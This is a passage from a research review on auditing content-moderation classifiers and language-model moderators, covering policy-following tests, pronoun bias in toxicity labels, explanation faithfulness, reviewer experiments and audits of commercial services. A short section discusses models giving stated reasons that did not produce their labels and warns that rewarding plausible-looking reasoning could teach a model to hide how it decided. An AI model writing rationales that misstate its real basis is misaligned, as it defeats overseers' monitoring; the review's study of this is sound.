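In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small language models decide whether to remove or allow posts, first without any criteria and then under a stricter or more permissive policy. In one test, the stricter policy required removing slurs and derogatory or offensive language. Given this policy, Llama 3.1 reversed 48.0% of its earlier decisions to allow a post. Fine-tuning the model on examples labelled under the same policy reversed only 21.3%, which Barreto and colleagues interpret as greater resistance to the policy.

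However, they counted every post that the model had first allowed, whether or not the stricter policy banned it. Their percentages imply that 99 of these 127 posts contained neither hate speech nor offensive language, so the model was right to keep allowing them. The fine-tuned model reversed its decision on 22 of the other 28 (79%). With the policy only in the prompt, the model reversed 61 decisions, so it must have removed at least 33 harmless posts, which they counted as successes.

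### Crossing rules with cases

A classifier can also score well on a benchmark without using the policy, because descriptions of violations often sound like wrongdoing regardless of the policy. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simple model that used only the words of each case, without the policy. The model reached an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench, a benchmark for policy-following models. AUROC is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random compliant case, so chance is 0.5.

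To prevent this, they built 200 sets of two rules and two cases, in which each case breaks one rule and complies with the other. The following set illustrates the design:

| | Firm kept the data for 400 days | Firm deleted the data after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep data for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Neither the rule nor the case predicts the label by itself. Nor can a classifier succeed by adding a score r for how strict the rule sounds to a score s for how bad the case sounds, and reporting a violation when the total is positive. It would need

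r₁ + s₁ > 0 and r₂ + s₂ > 0, but r₁ + s₂ ≤ 0 and r₂ + s₁ ≤ 0.

Added together, the first two conditions require r₁ + r₂ + s₁ + s₂ to be positive, while the last two require it to be zero or negative. The classifier has to compare the case with the rule.

Random guessing would get all four labels right in 6.25% of sets. LPG, the policy-following model that Li and colleagues developed, did so in 1.0%, and a general-purpose model that had to answer in a single token did so in none. Scores this far below chance would be expected from a classifier that ignores the rule, because it gives each case the same verdict under both rules and so always gets half the labels wrong. When the general-purpose model reasoned step by step, it got all four right in about three-quarters of a sample of 40 sets (95% confidence interval 59% to 85%). Sadhu and colleagues caution that it also used more computation,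 so the result shows that the task is solvable but not that reasoning is necessary. They did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers.

Developers can also train models for this ability. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model trained on edited rules, such as rules with a new exemption, and on the correct labels recalculated after each edit.

### Exceptions and long policies

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *SafePyramid* whether models could name exactly the rules that a chatbot conversation broke. Each of 1,000 conversations came with three policies. The first had about 16 independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the third expressed about 33 rules in invented terminology. The table gives the share of conversations for which the list of broken rules was exactly right.

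| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Longer lists are harder to get exactly right even if no single rule is harder. GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% on the first policy to 35.3% on the second is weak evidence that exceptions confuse it, because both scores would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule if errors on different rules were independent. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's accuracy per rule fell from 94% to 87%. That model did much better when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, so its main difficulty seems to be working out how the rules in a long policy interact.

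Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook claims the chatbot had only quoted or denied for claims it endorsed. Models also often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

Majumdar and colleagues tested models on posts from Bluesky and varied how much of the platform's policy they gave them. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy reached an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only 27 of these posts broke the rules according to the researchers' labels, so both figures are imprecise. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Because models flag few posts to begin with, 95% to 96% of predictions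 still stayed the same as the level of detail varied.

Llama Guard did much worse than the general-purpose model it is built on, with an F1 of 0.14 compared with 0.44, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap. Putting a new policy in the prompt therefore doesn't always change the classifier's decisions much.

### Choosing the rule that a comment broke

Many online communities write their own rules, and their moderators may state which one a comment broke. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025), in *Asking For It*, used such records to train ModQ, which receives a comment with the community's full set of rules and picks the one it broke, if any. Their main data came from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit with public moderation logs. They collected 40,534 comments from 413 communities, including 19,016 that moderators had removed, along with the rules in force at the time.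 In 80% of removals, the moderator gave a rule number, and software matched each of the other explanations to the rule with the most similar wording. They also used 50,732 comments from Reddit.

ModQ has two versions, both built on BERT. ModQ-Extract marks the relevant passage in the list of rules, while ModQ-Select scores every rule against the comment and picks the one with the highest score. When training ModQ-Extract, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and removed one at random, sometimes the one the comment broke. This discouraged the model from memorising a rule's position.

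On Lemmy, ModQ-Select's F1 ranged from 0.76 for formatting rules to 0.97 for rules against revealing private information. It scored 0.87 on deciding whether a comment was acceptable at all. An earlier system, NormVio, scored 0.84 with only the comment and the community's name, so giving ModQ-Select the rules may have added little. The scores are also for broad categories such as harassment, so ModQ could pick the wrong rule within a category and still be counted as correct.

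A harder test used 20 communities and 20 rules that the researchers had left out of training. Both versions did worse on it, but still beat the earlier systems in most categories. This is better evidence that ModQ uses the wording of rules, although a new community's ban on personal attacks probably resembles many bans in the training data. ModQ-Select's most common error was to find no violation when a comment had broken a rule, especially one on civility, content or formatting, so moderators would see fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

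Samory and colleagues suggest that communities could use ModQ to try out new rules before adopting them. This would work only if ModQ's predictions changed correctly when someone edited a rule, which their experiments did not test.

### Labels that follow the word "you"

Language models are also replacing Perspective as a way to measure toxicity in research. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from CivilComments using the same question and definitions as the original human raters. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

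They then made counterfactual edits. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Replacing "you" with "they" in clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down a thread lowered the share flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Making the reverse edit in other comments raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

The edits change more than a pronoun. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the reader, while the version with "they" is aimed at someone else. Haiku might be detecting real hostility that the raters missed. But the pattern was just as strong among comments in which no rater had found anything toxic or insulting, where the share flagged rose from 8.3% without "you" to 42.9% with four or more uses of the word.

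All seven language models in the study had this bias. Even when each model flagged only as many comments as the raters did, it was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with at least four such words as one with none. This can distort research findings, such as how toxicity changes with depth in a thread, because deeper replies address other people more often. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of this discrepancy in a 5% sample.

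Showing Haiku the comment being replied to increased the discrepancy. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that addressing someone is not toxic in itself was meant to reduce the discrepancy, but increased it by 0.26 points per level. Adding eight examples labelled by the raters increased it by 0.29 points, but also raised Haiku's agreement with the raters (kappa) from 0.25 to 0.27. A platform that chose its prompt by agreement alone would therefore have picked one that increased the discrepancy.

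### Whether the stated reason produced the label

Research gives reason to be cautious about language models' explanations of their own answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". This pushed the models towards "(A)" on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models which words had determined a label, then removed those words and had the models classify the text again. They also tested other kinds of explanation and found that the most faithful kind depended on the model and the task.

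A moderation model can give reasons before or after its label. In its guide, OpenAI advises asking the model to "decide, then justify briefly", and the rationale comes last in the guide's example output. A rationale written after the label cannot have produced that label, though it may summarise earlier reasoning that did.

An auditor can check a stated reason by editing the text, as with any other rule, or by editing the policy. For example, a model might flag a comment for comparing a protected group to animals. If it still flags the comment after the auditor deletes the rule against such comparisons, the stated reason was not necessary for the decision. The comment should break only that rule, because otherwise another rule could justify the flag.

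Sadhu and colleagues ran a policy test like this on LPG. LPG correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time. But when they replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, and left everything else unchanged, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. An auditor who checked only the citations would have concluded that LPG was following the policy.

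Majumdar and colleagues asked models to support their labels with excerpts from Bluesky's 177 rules. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules. The researchers interpret this as reliance on a limited part of the policy, but many rules may not have applied to any of the 1,000 posts in that test. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed about how to label adult content, each tended to cite the rules for its own label. This would happen if the rules determined the labels, but also if the models chose a label first and then found a matching rule. Deleting the cited rules would help distinguish these explanations.

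The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest when the model writes it before the label, because the reasoning can then affect the decision. Reasoning evidently changes some decisions, though not always for the better. In the crossed test, step-by-step reasoning raised the same model's share of fully correct sets from zero to about three-quarters. Turning on reasoning in Nemotron raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for films.

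A model's reasoning can also be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. If gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning applies a rule that the policy doesn't contain, a moderator can investigate. OpenAI warns in its technical report that the reasoning may reflect neither the supplied policy nor OpenAI's own. OpenAI deliberately did not train the models to produce a particular kind of reasoning, and it has joined other laboratories in urging developers to consider how their choices affect people's ability to monitor reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning for looking correct, a model could learn to write acceptable reasons for decisions it had reached in some other way.

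But reasoning can look sound and still leave out what influenced the label. Extended thinking increased Haiku's discrepancy from 1.24 to 2.07 percentage points per level of replies. A moderator could read a well-argued explanation of why a comment was insulting and not know that Haiku would have passed the same comment with "they" instead of "you". To find out, the moderator would have to make that edit and run the model again.

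## What reviewers can predict and find with rules

Reviewers use rules for at least four tasks. They predict how a classifier will label a new text, change a label by editing a text, identify the kinds of text on which they can trust the classifier, and look for faults that nobody has told them about. A reviewer can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others because each needs different knowledge.

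Suppose a detector of fake hotel reviews adds up a weight for each word and calls a review fake if the total is above zero. A reviewer who knows that "Chicago" has a weight of +1.5 can lower the total for any review that mentions Chicago by deleting the word. To predict the label, the reviewer would also need to know roughly what the weights of the other hundred words add up to. Even a reviewer who could do both might not know whether the detector should respond to "Chicago".

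### Predicting a label and changing it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested prediction and editing in the same experiment. It used two detectors of fake hotel reviews: a logistic regression on single words, which was right on 87.8% of reviews, and a BERT classifier, which was right on 89.8%. People get about 60% right, so participants could not reliably predict the detectors' labels by judging for themselves whether the reviews were fake.

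The 173 crowdworkers, in seven groups of about 25, each worked for 90 minutes. For every review, they guessed the detector's label and then had up to three minutes to edit the text so that the label would change. The screen showed the detector's new confidence after each edit. They were not allowed to change what the review said about the stay, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a rude receptionist. Each person did 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice reviews. Five of the groups saw explanations during practice, but no group saw them during the test reviews.

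One group saw the logistic regression's own word weights as highlights in the text. Three groups working with BERT saw highlights from LIME, Integrated Gradients, or a "student" model. The student was another logistic regression, which Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT's label on 88.2% of them, so it served as a simple global surrogate. A fifth group saw the student's highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

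| Detector | Explanation during practice | Labels predicted correctly | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in test | Fall in confidence in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
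| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Student's word weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Student's word weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved predictions. The group with the word list predicted BERT's labels slightly less accurately than the group with no explanation, but changed two and a half times as many labels in the test.

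The attributions for single texts, from LIME and Integrated Gradients, did not help in the test. The student's weights alone may have helped a little. Arora and colleagues estimate that the weights lowered BERT's confidence by a further 5.0 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 10.7). Adding the word list raised the estimate to 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9). Much of the difference is probably because participants can remember a listed word and use it in the next review, whereas a highlight applies to only one review. In the test, about 18% of insertions and 17% of deletions by the group with the list involved listed words.

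The result is also some evidence that BERT relies on words in the list. The control group could edit just as freely and also saw BERT's responses, so its edits are a baseline for the effect of rewriting in general.

Inaccurate explanations can't be the only reason highlights taught people so little. The logistic regression's weights are exactly what it uses, and participants who could see them changed over four times as many labels as the control group during practice. In the test, without the weights, the two groups changed almost the same number. Arora and colleagues describe the extra fall in confidence as significant, but their interval for it, from −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero.

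Participants also readily followed unhelpful highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth 67.2% of the time with LIME and 47.1% with the student's weights, yet editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less. How closely reviewers follow an explanation is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

Predicting a classifier's output may be too hard for reviewers when many features matter. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on property prices in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Many rule summaries are far longer than eight features.

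### Eighteen people and ten prompts

Gajcin and colleagues gave the prediction task to 18 people from their own organisation, IBM. One group saw rules that GloVE had extracted from a guardrail model, and the other saw GELPE's rules. Each person predicted whether the model would label each of 10 prompts from XSTest as harmful. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

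If each group had nine people, the difference is about two predictions out of 90. Even if the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +16 points. Nobody made predictions without rules, so the experiment also can't show whether either set of rules helped. If the guardrail model was LlamaGuard and the prompts were typical of XSTest, participants could have scored at least 61% by answering "harmless" every time.

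The accuracy of the rules limits how well a reader can use them to predict a classifier's outputs. GloVE's rules matched LlamaGuard on only 60% of XSTest prompts, so a reader who applied them perfectly would have predicted LlamaGuard's outputs correctly only about 60% of the time. Gajcin and colleagues also report that participants struggled to understand the rules. Asking each participant both what the rules imply for a prompt and what the guardrail model will do would separate errors caused by misunderstanding the rules from errors caused by inaccurate rules.

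Participants rated GloVE higher on every satisfaction measure, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04). Because the study tested several ratings, this result could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, people found GloVE's rules more useful even though they predicted hardly any better with them.

### Marking where to trust a toxicity classifier

Moderators can set up Reddit's AutoModerator tool to report every comment that contains a chosen word. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, combined such rules with a toxicity classifier. Under conditional delegation, a comment is reported only if it contains a chosen word and the classifier labels it toxic. The person who writes the rules thus decides which comments to trust the classifier on. Lai and colleagues tried this partly because moderators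 of one Reddit community had asked them to shut down a version of their classifier that flagged too many harmless comments.

The study recruited 240 crowdworkers and excluded six who did badly on simple questions about toxicity. About 30 people used each combination of four interfaces and two collections of comments. Everyone could search for a word and read the comments that contained it.

- In the manual version, participants saw no information from the classifier, and their rules reported every comment that contained a chosen word.
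- In the label version, they also saw the classifier's label for each comment.
- In the highlight version, they saw the labels and the words on which the classifier had based each toxic label.
- In the word-list version, they saw all of this and the 15 words that the classifier used most often as grounds for its labels.

The classifier, built on BERT, was trained on Wikipedia comments. Its F1 was about 0.8 on a collection of other Wikipedia comments and about 0.6 on a collection from Reddit. Even when Lai and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.93, its precision on Reddit reached only 0.58.

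Each participant wrote at least ten rules and earned a bonus based on a "reward", the number of toxic comments reported minus the number of harmless ones. Lai and colleagues also measured precision in two ways. Average precision is the mean precision of a participant's individual rules. Union precision is the share of toxic comments among all those the rules report together, so common words count for more. Suppose one word reports 90 toxic and 10 harmless comments, another reports 600 toxic and 400 harmless, and no comment contains both words. Average precision is then 75%, while union precision is 690/1,100, or about 63%.

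| Comparison | Wikipedia comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, rules with classifier against classifier alone | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Average precision against manual rules | Higher with all three interfaces (p < 0.001) | No significant difference between interfaces (p = 0.864) |
| Union precision against manual rules | Higher with all three interfaces (p < 0.001) | Lower with the word list (p = 0.004), otherwise no significant difference |
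| Reward against manual rules | Higher with labels (p = 0.004), highlights (p = 0.007) and word list (p < 0.001) | Lower with the word list (p = 0.018), otherwise no significant difference |

On Wikipedia comments, people and the classifier together did better than either alone. On Reddit, people's rules made the classifier more precise, but people would have done at least as well by ignoring the classifier.

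Beating the classifier alone is the easier test. Comments that contain a slur are more likely to be toxic, so limiting almost any toxicity classifier to such comments will raise its precision. Whether the classifier then adds anything depends on what it passes. For a given word,

change in reward = harmless comments passed − toxic comments passed,

where the change is relative to reporting every comment with that word. Suppose a swear word appears in 600 toxic and 400 harmless comments, and the classifier flags 540 and 100 of them. It passes 300 harmless and 60 toxic comments, so the reward rises by 240, from 200 to 440. Now suppose a slur appears in 950 toxic and 50 harmless comments, and the classifier flags 800 and 20. The reward falls by 120, from 900 to 780, although precision rises from 95% to about 98%. The Reddit collection had two slurs for which reporting every comment gave a very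 high reward, and manual rules could make full use of them.

The classifier was more useful for words that are harmless in most contexts. On Wikipedia, "you" worked poorly as a manual rule but well as a delegation rule, because the classifier could often distinguish a personal attack from an ordinary reply.

People wrote more rules per minute with the list of 15 words than with labels alone (p = 0.031), and their rules overlapped more with the words the classifier used most. But Lai and colleagues had chosen the 15 words by how often the classifier used them, not by how often it was right. On Reddit, only six of the 15 gave higher precision than the classifier had on its own.

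Lai and colleagues think the list led participants to adopt common but imprecise words, such as the f-word, without checking them. But the popularity of that word can't explain the result, because on Reddit the same share of participants (58.6%) chose it with the list as with only the labels. Other listed words may have mattered more, such as "idiot", which was among the ten most popular rules only in the group with the list and was less precise than the classifier alone.

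Participants seem not to have noticed how much worse the classifier was on Reddit. On a five-point scale, those who worked with the classifier rated their confidence in it at 3.63 on average and their confidence in their own rules at 3.73. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two collections or between interfaces.

Comments without any of the chosen words don't affect precision or the reward in this task, so a participant could earn the full bonus without discovering the classifier's faults on those comments, such as missing most threats or flagging harmless mentions of a religion.

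### Words that look wrong

Some associations that look strange are sound, though a reviewer looking for faults will probably question them. In reviews of car products, for example, "fit" predicts a negative opinion, because customers take a good fit for granted and mention it mainly when something does not fit.

In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tested how to explain words that strongly influence a classifier but whose meaning is unclear or seems opposite to the sentiment the classifier links them to. They took the words from logistic regression classifiers they had trained on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product. Each of 300 participants judged four words. For each word, they decided whether it pointed to a positive or negative review, described situations in which people might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat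 it as strong evidence.

One group of 50 had no help. The other five groups, also of 50, had one or two of these tools:

- a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained it
- common phrases around the word, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for "minutes".

Without help, participants chose the right direction 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They both chose the right direction and accepted the word as strong evidence 25% of the time, also no better than guessing.

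The pie chart significantly improved both results, unsurprisingly, since a chart showing that most reviews with "problems" are positive practically gives the answer. But participants with only the chart struggled to describe when people would use the word that way. They also did not rate the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than the group without tools did. Adding example reviews or phrases to the chart improved all three ratings. Participants in every group were moderately confident in their individual answers.

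The experiment shows that people can learn why a sound feature is sound, but not whether they would recognise a bad one. Qu and colleagues deliberately excluded words that a classifier had learned by accident, so the right answer to the question about strong evidence was always yes. A tool that made every association look reasonable would therefore have done well. An auditor would need to know whether the same examples and phrases also lead people to accept a shortcut, such as the names of frequent posters that a newsgroup classifier had learned to associate with atheism.

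Qu and colleagues cite a worrying experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as evidence of the reviews' sentiment. Participants made up reasons why those words were predictive.

### Finding a fault nobody has described

Lam and colleagues' experiment with IndieLabel, the tool that compares Perspective's scores with a user's predicted ratings, came closest to testing whether non-experts can find unknown faults in a deployed classifier. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), each of the 17 participants first rated about 20 texts. These covered the whole range of scores, with extra ones near the threshold between toxic and non-toxic.

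Participants then picked a topic or created one from a string of related words, such as several synonyms for "idiot". An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

The researchers chose Perspective partly because experts had already audited it, so they could compare the reports with known faults. Participants worked independently, so the overlap between their findings and the experts' is encouraging evidence that people without technical training can find real faults. But all 17 participants used the tool, so the comparison doesn't show how many faults they would have found by reading comments and scores without it.

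Findings that no expert audit had reported, such as Perspective's treatment of reclaimed slurs, could not be checked against one. Agreement between participants provides some support, but Stanford HAI reports that they agreed about only some failures. Some participants objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it banned from their community. The same scores would be wrong by one standard and correct by the other, and more data about Perspective could not settle which standard to apply.

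*Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, describes a public version of the tool whose users can submit such reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of flaws in AI systems. As an example of what users can contribute, the paper cites Twitter's image-cropping software. Twitter had apparently tested it for gender and racial bias before release and found none, but in 2020 users noticed that it tended to focus on white faces and on women.

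The Twitter users and the IndieLabel participants compared the system's outputs with their own judgment on subjects they knew well, rather than starting from rules about the system. A rule summary could point them to subjects they would not have thought of, but it could also lead them away from the fault.

### Why plausible rules can raise trust without exposing faults

The classifier in the earlier example flags 30 of 100 comments, and 24 of those contain an insult. A reviewer who knows only that it is a toxicity filter would probably guess that it flags insults. The rule "it flags comments that contain an insult" confirms this guess but adds almost nothing to what the reviewer can predict. It does not cover the six flagged comments without an insult, where the possible faults are. The reviewer may now feel surer about the classifier and look less hard for those faults.

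High fidelity does not prevent this, since a rule can score highly by matching the classifier on ordinary cases. J-Miner's rules, for example, matched classifiers much less often on the texts the classifiers got wrong.

Reviewers can also miss a fault when each part of a rule seems relevant. In FIND, crowdworkers kept the features that responded to abusive phrases about women, but nobody had asked them whether those features would also respond to harmless comments that mention women.

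Extra information about a model can lead people to support it even when that information has nothing to do with the model's fault. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that made decisions about bar exam candidates. One group of 28 people saw a candidate's profile, the decision and basic information about the model's origin. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics, and a third group of 28 saw further details. The researchers measured how often participants agreed with the model and searched their written comments for signs that they had noticed discrimination by race or gender. They concluded that the additional detail led people to support a discriminatory model without good reason. The model did not classify texts, but fidelity scores and long rule lists could have a similar effect on someone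 auditing a text classifier.

Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether reviewers can detect faults. The share of reviewers who reject a faulty classifier is also a poor measure, because suspicious reviewers might reject every classifier. An experiment needs a sound classifier as well, so that researchers can subtract the false alarms. The figures below are invented to show the difference this makes.

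| Group | Reject the faulty classifier | Reject the sound classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Plausible rules that omit the fault | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Rules that expose the fault | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The plausible rules made people trust both classifiers more but did not help them tell the two apart. If the researchers had tested only the sound classifier, these rules would have looked like an improvement, because fewer people rejected that classifier.

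### Testing whether rules help reviewers find faults

In a convincing experiment, researchers would plant a fault in a classifier. They could train one toxicity classifier to flag harmless comments that mention a religion and a second one without this fault. They would then extract rules from both by the same automatic method, without editing the rules to include the fault. They would randomly assign each reviewer one of the classifiers, along with its extracted rules, equally plausible rules that carry no information about it, or no rules. All reviewers would have the same amount of time and could test the classifier on their own comments.

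Reviewers should not know that there is a fault or what kind it is. To get credit, they would have to describe the fault and produce new comments that show it, because a vague complaint about bias could be a lucky guess. The researchers would measure trust separately.

The researchers would also have to check whether the extracted rules stated the fault. Even the best method in Sovrano's tests often failed to recover the exact planted condition. Reviewers can't be blamed for missing a fault that the rules omit. But if they miss one that the rules state, better extraction won't help, and the researchers should look at how reviewers read the rules.

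*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends running a pilot without explanations to see what people can already do. The study reanalysed two experiments in which people labelled texts with help from an AI system. When people were detecting deceptive texts, the explanations contained useful information they lacked, and all three kinds improved their decisions. When people were judging sentiment, most of the explanations offered almost nothing beyond what they already knew, so the researchers could have predicted before the experiment that those explanations would not help. Neither experiment asked people to find a classifier's faults, but the same kind of pilot would work for an audit. It would show which faults people find unaided, so researchers could choose rules that cover the others.

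The comparison should also include automatic search. Ravuru and Srivastava note that earlier approaches to spurious patterns needed a person to identify them, while their own software proposes and tests patterns without one. If the software finds the planted fault in most runs, reviewers with rules would add something only if they found it more often, found faults that no line of code can describe, or judged which of the software's findings matter.

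Most of these experiments used crowdworkers, who may lack a moderator's knowledge of what is normal in a community. Lai and colleagues expect experienced moderators to write better delegation rules, but none took part in their experiment.

Finally, the groups have to be large enough. Suppose 20% of reviewers find the fault without rules and 40% find it with them. Researchers would need about 80 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. With 30 per group, as in the experiment on conditional delegation, the chance would be about 40%.

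## Auditing deployed moderation systems from outside

Researchers who test reviewers in an experiment usually have the classifier on their own computers. Outside auditors of a company's moderation system can read the public policy but can seldom see the model, its training data or its thresholds. Some have a query interface, which accepts any text and returns a label or score. Others have only a record of past decisions, such as a collection of removed posts.

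An auditor who can query a moderation system can edit a text, resubmit it and see whether the label changes. Past decisions alone are enough to fit rules and measure their fidelity, but not to find out how the system would have treated an edited post.

### Turning a rule into test texts

The live-streaming platform Twitch allows some otherwise prohibited words when the speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. To test this exemption, an auditor could pick one such word and write pairs of messages, one in which the speaker attacks somebody with the word and one in which the speaker proudly applies it to themselves. Under the policy, Twitch should block the attack and allow the self-description. People who know the community should confirm these expected labels before the auditor sends the messages.

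If Twitch blocks both messages, it is not applying the exemption to them, probably because of the word they share. If it allows both, it is missing the attack. HateCheck, an earlier collection of test texts, covers several such distinctions, including reclaimed slurs, negation and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech and often quote it).

One failure proves that the system does not follow the rule on that text. It does not show how often the system fails on real traffic, because the auditor chose the texts. It also does not show whether the model, the threshold or an unclear policy caused the failure. A pass proves less, because the system may still fail on similar texts. If it passes all n tests of one kind, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for similar texts is about 3/n, so 60 passes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 5%.

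### Five commercial moderation services

Websites that don't build their own classifier can send comments to a commercial service. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The audit used more than five million queries, made between March and August 2024.

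The texts came from four datasets that people had already labelled. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short posts, many of them openly hateful. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written statements that express hate without slurs. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed.

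| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

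Every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain and missed about a third or more of the hate in ToxiGen. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably too low, because the paper also gives OpenAI's accuracy there as 70.3%. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that would mean it missed about 54% of the hate.

Some of these errors come from the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts, but its AUROC was 0.83, so it usually gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one. A website could catch many more hateful texts by lowering the threshold, but it would also flag more harmless ones. Google's AUROC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have helped much.

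Perspective's AUROC also depends heavily on the texts used to test it. Jigsaw's documentation reports 0.97 to 0.99. Hartmann and colleagues found 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

To compare groups, they calculated AUROC on sets in which half the texts were about one group and half came from the whole dataset. The table gives the results for ToxiGen.

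| Service | Women | Black people | Disabled people | Jewish people | Muslims | LGBTQIA+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Microsoft | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Perspective | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

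Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. On Civil Comments, four of the five services had their lowest or second-lowest score among the eight groups on texts about Black people. These scores don't support the paper's claim that texts about Black people were moderated more accurately than texts about any other group except women.

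These disagreements are with the people who labelled the datasets, and not necessarily with the services' own policies. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not describe in detail how they define hate speech for their models, so the researchers had to match each service's categories to each dataset's labels. Google tells customers in its documentation not to depend on its scores "for reliability or accuracy", so an auditor has no promised standard to test.

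### Which words caused the errors

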